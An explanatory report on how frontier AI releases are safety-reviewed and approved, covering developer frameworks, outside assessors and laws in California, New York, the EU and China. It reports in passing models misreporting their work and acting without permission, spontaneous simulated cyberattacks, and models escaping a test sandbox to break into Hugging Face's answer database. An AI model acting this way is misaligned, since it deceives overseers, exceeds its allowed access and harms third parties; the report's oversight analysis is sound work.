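# Safety review and approval of AI releases: order, timing and finality

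## What is decided before an AI release, and who decides it

Safety review of an AI release takes place after an AI system is built and before people can use it. Someone tests the system, and someone decides whether to release it. The system may be a chatbot, a tool for finding flaws in software or the program that drives a taxi. Much of the recent argument concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have mostly tested and released these models on their own authority. That arrangement came under strain in 2026, when models still in testing broke into other organisations' computers.

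The safety review before an AI release has two parts, which people often treat as one. The safety assessment is the testing and analysis that establish what a system can do, what could go wrong and how well its safeguards work. The go-ahead decision permits the system's release, with or without conditions.

Suppose a company builds a model that answers pharmacists' questions about doses. A laboratory asks it 1,000 questions and reports four dangerous answers, all about small children. That report is an assessment, and a pharmacist who reads it still does not know whether she may use the model. Someone has to decide whether four dangerous answers in 1,000 is tolerable, perhaps on condition that the model refuses questions about children. If nobody decides, the report goes unused. A company can also take a go-ahead decision without a proper assessment, for example if the head of sales ships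 the model when the laboratory's work is half finished.

Criteria written beforehand should link the findings of a safety assessment to the release decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys risk-management standards in which the organisation compares its findings with such criteria. If the risk is too high, the organisation adds safeguards and assesses the system again, releasing it only once the risk is acceptable. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but frontier AI developers set their own thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers apply these thresholds unevenly. Some treat a crossed threshold as a reason to stop and others as a trigger for stronger protections, so the same findings could lead to a release at one company and a halt at another.

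OpenAI's handling of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 shows both acts. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead without asking permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. After these findings, the company judged that the model fell short of its bar and did not launch it. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and having it give up too easily. No test result can determine how to balance the two. On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a study of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, that model spontaneously carried out cyberattacks far more often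 than two older models, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). The study was only an assessment and did not permit or prohibit anything.

### The stages at which a decision can fall

Access to a frontier model usually widens in steps rather than all at once. Somebody can approve or refuse each step, and many models never reach the last one.

Some decisions are made while the model is still in training. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for new caution: OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that the forthcoming Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it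 does, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, according to the passage quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had also paused some advanced training. In late September OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. The companies made all these decisions themselves. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had suggested that regulators might one day approve particular training runs in advance, as they approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

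The next stage is use inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. This stage can be risky because staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards than the public will get, and the company may let a model read its code, run programs or start new training runs. The Hugging Face break-in involved models at this stage. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of an unreleased model and of versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails. The models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the answers, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run the test.

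Companies have begun to review models before using them internally. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's alignment, meaning how far the model behaves as its developers intend, before letting its staff use it more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. A decision to allow internal use therefore rests on less evidence than a later decision. Outsiders also know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release, as Ziosi and colleagues note.

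A developer may then decide to release the model to trusted partners, a selected group of organisations, while still withholding it from the public. Mythos Preview stopped at this stage in April 2026. Anthropic reported that its own staff used the model heavily and that certain customers had it in a limited preview, but it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. Ball writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the partners included JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft, and that the purpose was to repair weaknesses the model had found in important software.

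General availability means that anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. OpenAI refused to make GPT-6.1 Astra generally available. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer keeps some control after approving the release and can tighten a filter, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Withdrawal stops further use, but it may be expensive and does not repair harm already done.

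Publishing the weights removes that control. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it without the developer. People can copy the file to any number of machines, and no one has a list of the copies. They can also alter the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A regulator or court could order the developer to take the file off its website, but existing copies would still work. Al-Ittihad's *نحو معيار أفضل لقياس خطورة الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an opinion column in an Emirati newspaper, argues that intelligence services, criminal gangs and hobbyists can all have such a model once it is out, and that the only sure protection is not to publish it. That seems right for a model whose danger lies in its abilities, and it means that the evidence has to be gathered before the decision to publish. Some of that evidence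 can come from closed models, whose weights are unpublished. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, has described their abilities as a good guide to what open models may do later, which is a reason to test closed models early.

### Who can test, permit or stop

Five kinds of body take part. Their powers differ more than their names suggest.

| Body | What it can usually do | What it usually cannot do |
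|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test its own system; decide on release where the law leaves the choice to it; withdraw a system it hosts | Release a system that legally needs someone else's permission |
| Independent assessor | Test and advise, with whatever access the developer grants | Permit or stop a release |
| Government tester | Test and advise, sometimes with secret information | Permit or stop a release, unless a law gives it that power |
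| Regulator or licensing body | Permit, refuse, attach conditions or order a stop, within its legal powers | Act outside those powers |
| Court | Review a public body's decision; in some cases order a stop | Open a case on its own initiative |

An assessor's influence depends on who must act on its findings. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in early December 2026 six companies that had signed an accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. Such an auditor can report problems to a company's board, but the board still decides how to respond. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants compulsory government review, accepts that outside testers help developers but contends that they lack the capacity and security clearances to take the government's place, according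 to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Government testers have security clearances but often have no power to decide on a release. In the United States, the tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its parent agency's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for telling the public about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

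Under licensing rules, by contrast, a company may not release a system until a public body has approved it. In the "release gate" that Belfield proposed, independent testers would supply the evidence, and the regulator would then authorise the model or require more tests or stronger safeguards.

A public body can also have the power to stop a system without the power to permit it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This would be a stop order, which suspends or restricts a system that needed no prior permission. Courts generally review what an agency has already done, but a draft bill from Anthropic would involve them much earlier. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its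 Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model under that bill, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. There would have to be a foreseeable, near-term danger that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

### What it means for a decision to be final and reviewable

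A public body's decision is final when the body has finished deliberating and the decision has legal effect, so that someone may now do something or must stop doing it. It is reviewable when a court can examine whether the body acted lawfully. Finality and reviewability usually go together because courts prefer not to intervene while an agency is still deliberating. Courts have detailed tests for deciding when an agency has finished.

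If the law required a medicines agency to approve the pharmacists' model, the laboratory's report and an email in which the agency's staff say they are inclined to refuse would both be preparatory acts. Preparatory acts are steps towards the final decision, and usually nobody can challenge them separately. The signed refusal would be the final decision.

A final answer matters to the company because it can plan around it. It can sign contracts and promise a date after an approval, or challenge a refusal in court. A review that stays open for months may be worse than a refusal, because the product sits idle and there is no decision to appeal.

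Suppose the agency approves the model, and an affected third party, such as the mother of a small child, thinks it should not have. The approval gives her a decision to challenge in court, if the law lets her sue at all. If the company had released the model on its own authority, there would probably have been no public decision for a court to review, and she might have had to wait until something went wrong and then claim damages.

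Finality partly protects the agency, because its staff can test, argue and change their minds without defending every draft before a judge. Once the agency has decided, it loses some freedom to reconsider and has to stand by its reasons. A court will normally judge those reasons on the record, meaning the documents and evidence the agency had before it at the time.

A company's decision about its own model is rarely final. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, while AFP reported that the company would not release it. The difference had little legal importance because the decision was the company's own. If a regulator's decision had been equally unclear, the company would not have known whether to appeal or wait.

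### The position in December 2026

No US federal statute requires prior approval of frontier models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, invites developers to let the government test certain models early, but disclaims any "governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*). The White House accord is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Gottheimer's bill to require review before deployment is in committee, and so is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would require government approval (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have not yet agreed on a new text (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026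 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The federal government can still stop a model under existing powers, as it did with Anthropic in June. Kwon and Casper list documents that companies must file under other rules, without having to wait for approval. European rules require detailed model reports when a company puts certain general-purpose models on the market, and the California and New York laws require quarterly summaries on internal use. California does require approval for driverless taxis, and a company needs permits before it can carry paying passengers.

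## The order of steps inside the developer

Without a licensing law, a frontier developer's own rules usually determine which tests come before a release and who approves it. Anthropic publishes its rules as the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI as the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind as the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies adopted these documents voluntarily, but California and the European Union now attach legal duties to them.

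In a full procedure, the developer tests early versions of the model during training, then the version it plans to release, then safeguards such as filters that block questions about weapons. Staff write up the findings, and colleagues who did not do the work check the report for flaws. Someone then recommends whether to release the model, and a named person decides. The developer informs the board of the decision and publishes a version of the report without the sensitive parts. No company follows these steps exactly, and companies differ most in the last few.

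### Which version the testers see

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Testing a checkpoint gives them more time to fix problems before launch. If three weeks of tests start four weeks before launch, a bad result leaves one week to fix the problem. The same result two months earlier would leave time to retrain. But later training can add skills or weaken refusals, so a clean result on a checkpoint may not hold for the finished model.

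OpenAI based its August warning about Astra's hacking ability on a few days of internal tests of the unreleased model. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion on the evening of 6 August, with the help of expert assessments, and announced it the next day. If OpenAI had tested only the finished model, the warning would have come after training ended.

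A worrying result from a checkpoint is useful immediately, but a reassuring one needs confirmation. The group that later became METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had tested early versions of GPT-4 as part of the Alignment Research Center. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the group said in 2023 that it still had to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's risky abilities. Fine-tuning is extra training, which a tester can use to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

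OpenAI's later practice was mixed. The company reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3 model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that tests at OpenAI often used earlier checkpoints instead of the released model, which a former member of its technical staff called bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it without access to the final version or an account of the training in between. A developer can avoid this dispute by repeating the few most important tests on the final version and recording which version produced each result.

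The settings used in testing also matter, because many models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. For the *GPT-5.6 August update*, OpenAI ran its safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings because most use happens there. It tested for dangerous abilities at the maximum setting to find their upper limit. Both choices make sense, but a good safety score at the lowest setting is only indirect evidence about safety at the highest.

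Hurried tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic's public history of its policy (2026) lists shortfalls from the first year. Some evaluations omitted basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. One round finished three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It began tracking the gaps in technique, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months because the shorter cycle had encouraged rushed work.

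Tests of safeguards have to come late because they need the filters and access rules that will apply to users. They are also the easiest tests to cut when a launch date is fixed, which is a good reason to give them their own place in the schedule.

### From the written report to the decision

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Other staff then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans for development or deployment can proceed. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them.

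The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, receive the report only after that decision, and they normally have no vote. But if the decision rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose so much, both must approve the report. This extra check seems well placed, because a company in a race will find that argument the easiest to accept.

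Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than for each release. Each report covers all its public models and the riskiest of its internal ones. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. The schedule allows more thorough reports, but Anthropic may approve a model based partly on a report written months earlier about its predecessors.

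Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and a separate internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

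Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, when a model reaches a critical capability level, a corporate governance body must find its safety case adequate before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Internal experts, with outside reviewers in some cases | Internal staff, with outside testers in some cases | Internal teams, with outside testers in some cases |
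| Who recommends | No separate body; the experts' report goes up with the criticism | Safety Advisory Group | No separate body named |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | A corporate governance body; no individual named |
| Who can overrule | Board and trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise they receive notice | Board | Nobody named |
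| Use inside the company | The officer approves relevant deployment decisions; a later Risk Report must review those on the riskiest models | Framework also covers significant agents used only in-house | Safety case also needed for large-scale internal use at the advanced AI-research levels |

The public may learn of an internal decision only afterwards. Once Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may be using the model during that time. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the greater attention that OpenAI's 2025 revision gave to misaligned models in internal use, but found the planned safeguards against them inadequate.

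At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who make the final decision also answer for the company's commercial success. A chief executive who controls both the launch date and the safety decision can settle a dispute quickly, but also bears the consequences of a delay and knows what competitors are about to release. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic's second signatory offers some protection, but that officer is still an employee. A board's power to reverse a decision helps only if the board learns of the decision before the launch.

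Many developers have not made clear who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, for the policy it had before its February 2026 rewrite. The median company scored zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. For serious steps such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider", and the researchers could not tell who held the final decision or a veto. The study scored only documents, so a company may work better than its framework suggests, but when a framework names no decision-maker, outsiders cannot tell whether the right person approved a release.

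### How long outside assessors have had

The clearest figures for particular releases come from the Financial Times report of April 2025. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, but two years later some had less than a week with o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI said that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the time it needed. Automation speeds up existing tests, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

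Some outside assessments are not tied to a launch. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed window, from 16 February to 16 March. Its access included the models' raw reasoning. A fixed window suits internal models because they have no launch date to work back from, and no release has to wait for the assessors to finish.

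The investigation after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face showed what assessors can do with very little time. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

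Under its policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers of a Risk Report to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it. The chief executive and the officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust. The reviewers receive it within a week of its going to those two bodies, so they are commenting on a decision already taken. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing external review before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this. That would be an improvement, but the two executives would still have decided first unless the review also came before their approval.

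### Assessors inside the company

In autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for outside assessors to work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company did so because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outsiders who see the material can at least report their conclusions.

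Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in a tier that needs approval to publish.

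OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
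- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

The details of a right to publish can matter a great deal, as Apollo's terms with OpenAI show. thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Requiring confirmation helps prevent Apollo from publishing a misunderstanding as fact, but it also gives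 OpenAI some control over evidence that only its staff can supply.

Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw, because publishing it early would help attackers. But if the finding concerns a model about to launch, the model may be on sale before the public can read the finding. To address this, a contract could let the assessor tell the board at once and publish the details later.

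Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. The critics are right that this falls short of an employee's access, but it is much more than an outside tester gets by sending questions to a finished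 model.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision regardless of what the reviewers write, and Apollo's work at OpenAI ends in two published reports. An assessor with no veto has to persuade executives, directors or the public, which is much easier before a launch than after it.

### Reports that come after the release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that summarises a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. The label made little difference to the people already using the model. A procedure that ties the card to "general availability" should define that term by who can use the model, because the developer chooses the label.

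Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published the report it had promised on the risk of sabotage by the model on 10 February. METR's review of the report appeared on 12 March, according to METR's list of reviews. Customers therefore had the model for five days before the public could read the report, and for five weeks before the public could read an outside opinion of it.

A later review led to changes. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its opinion of the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, along with an updated opinion that anticipated revisions to the report. Opus 4.6, which that section covered, had by then been on the market for three months. Outside criticism at that stage comes too late to inform the original release, though it can improve the next report.

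Developers can also change the rules shortly before applying them. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining the ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without fully meeting that commitment, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed warning-sign tests, which the newer policy lacked.

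Eight days before the same launch, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round the model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it well before a launch depended on it.

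GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the 2026 rewrite, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. It also warns that other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic publishes the new text and a record of the differences by the day it takes effect. The policy sets no minimum time between a rule change and a release that relies on it.

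## Notice, filing or approval: choosing what the law requires before release

A law can leave the release decision with the developer and still set conditions on the release. From lightest to heaviest, it can require the developer to publish a report, file a report with a public office before release, file and wait until the office accepts the filing, or get prior approval.

The pharmacists' model gave four dangerous answers in 1,000. If the law requires only publication, the company posts a summary of the test results and can release the model the same day, and nobody in government has to read the summary. If the company must file, an office also receives the results, perhaps with details too sensitive to publish, but the release does not wait for the office to read them. If the office has to accept the filing, it can send it back because the chapter on children is missing, but not because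 four dangerous answers are too many. A public body has to decide whether four is too many only if the law requires prior approval.

| Requirement | Earliest lawful release | What the office decides beforehand | Who answers for the go-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report | When the report is public | Nothing | Developer |
| File and proceed | When the report is filed | Nothing, though it may act later | Developer |
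| File and wait for acceptance | When the office accepts the filing | Whether the filing is complete | Developer |
| Prior approval | When the office says yes | Whether the risk is acceptable | Public body and developer |

The differences in the last column can decide lawsuits, as American medical device law shows. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker part that had reached the market by the lighter route, in which the maker notifies the regulator that a device is substantially equivalent to an older one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that federal law barred a patient's state-law claims over a catheter that had gone through full premarket approval. A legislature that introduces approval for AI models should therefore state whether approval protects the developer from damages claims, so that courts don't have to decide this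 after someone has been hurt.

### California: publish by release day

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to publish information about their models. It covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must put a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their own safety frameworks. A model card containing this information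 meets the requirement.

SB 53 lets a developer publish the report at the same time as the model, so the public may not see the evidence until the model is already on sale. But a large developer would now break the law if it published the card for a covered model three weeks after release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, even if it called the release experimental. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and exempts only access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Giving the model to outside testers therefore doesn't require a report, but releasing it to trusted partners for their own use, such as a bank looking for flaws in its own software, probably does.

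California's SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. The office keeps them confidential and has no power under SB 53 to stop the use they describe.

A large developer must also publish a safety framework, explain in it how the company reviews its assessments before deciding to deploy, and comply with it. Only the attorney general can sue for a violation, and the penalty is up to $1 million each. But the developer writes the framework and can change it. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the justification, so a model could reach customers under new rules before anyone outside the company has seen them. The penalty clause also applies only to large developers,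 so a smaller company with a frontier model must publish the basic report but faces no fine under this clause if it doesn't.

The legislature deliberately kept SB 53's requirements light. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a California State Assembly committee analysis called its successor "a very light-touch approach". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, while late ones leave people exposed, so the law makes companies produce evidence that later rules can use. The report acknowledges that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Until it has one, the state can more easily check whether a company's report exists than whether it is accurate.

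### New York: register the company, then publish

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a first version in 2025 that barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes it as closer to California's law. The final version drops the prohibition, and its transparency report has the same contents and deadline as California's.

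Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without keeping a current disclosure statement on file and paying its share of the regulator's costs. Although this resembles a licence, the developer can proceed once it has filed and paid, because the Act provides for no decision on whether a model is safe enough. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and contains nothing about what a model can do. The developer must renew it every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model or the reported information changes.

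The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. That is $365,000 over a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company in this class. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, and $3 million for each later one, if it publishes no transparency report, makes misleading statements or breaks its own framework. A state spokesperson would not explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

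A new office in the Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, runs the scheme and has opened its registration portal. Under DIGIT's current guidance, companies must submit summaries of internal-use risk within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT can also write rules and add reporting duties, such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks. That power could matter more than registration, because the office could ask for better evidence without a new statute.

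New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to test AI models. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and the RAISE Act does not give it access to unreleased models. Illinois will add independent compliance audits when SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. A proposed second RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and give regulators more authority to examine model development, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Such audits improve on a company's unsupported word, but a release does not have to wait for them unless the law says so.

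### The European Union: notify during training, report at release

In the European Union, the first deadline can fall months before release. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, the possibility of large-scale harm across the Union, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, and may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, therefore learns early that a model is coming, but little at that stage about its safety.

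Providers of such models must evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out steps for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only this chapter.

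A signatory first needs a safety framework, which it must confirm within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must also write a Safety and Security Model Report covering the model's abilities, the risks, the tests and safeguards, any reports by outside assessors and the reasons for going ahead. The AI Office must have access to this report by the time the signatory places the model on the EU market. The signatory may take up to 15 business days longer if the Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith and if the signatory promptly supplies an interim report that includes its reasons for proceeding. Customers could then be using the model for three weeks before the Office has the full analysis.

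This is a filing requirement, since the code lets the company proceed without waiting for an answer. The regulator sees much more than it would in California, but the public may see less. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only to the extent that doing so helps assess or reduce systemic risk.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, most of which had applied for a year. Acting through the AI Office, it can:

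- demand documents and information from the provider;
- evaluate the model, with access through a programming interface or to the source code, and appoint independent experts to do so;
- ask the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern;
- ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act calls the last two "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

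The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, did not postpone any of this. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those systems go through a separate conformity assessment. A developer that read only the headlines about postponement could easily have missed that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

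### China: a filing that works as an approval

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Carvao (2026) explains in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* that providers must carry out a security assessment and complete a filing if their services have "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this covers most chatbots open to the public. The Measures do not cover a company that uses a model only internally. It is less clear how they apply to a company that only publishes weights.

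The provider first tests its own service. Unlike the two American statutes, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 set pass marks for these tests. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. Under the 2024 document, at least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 test questions had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

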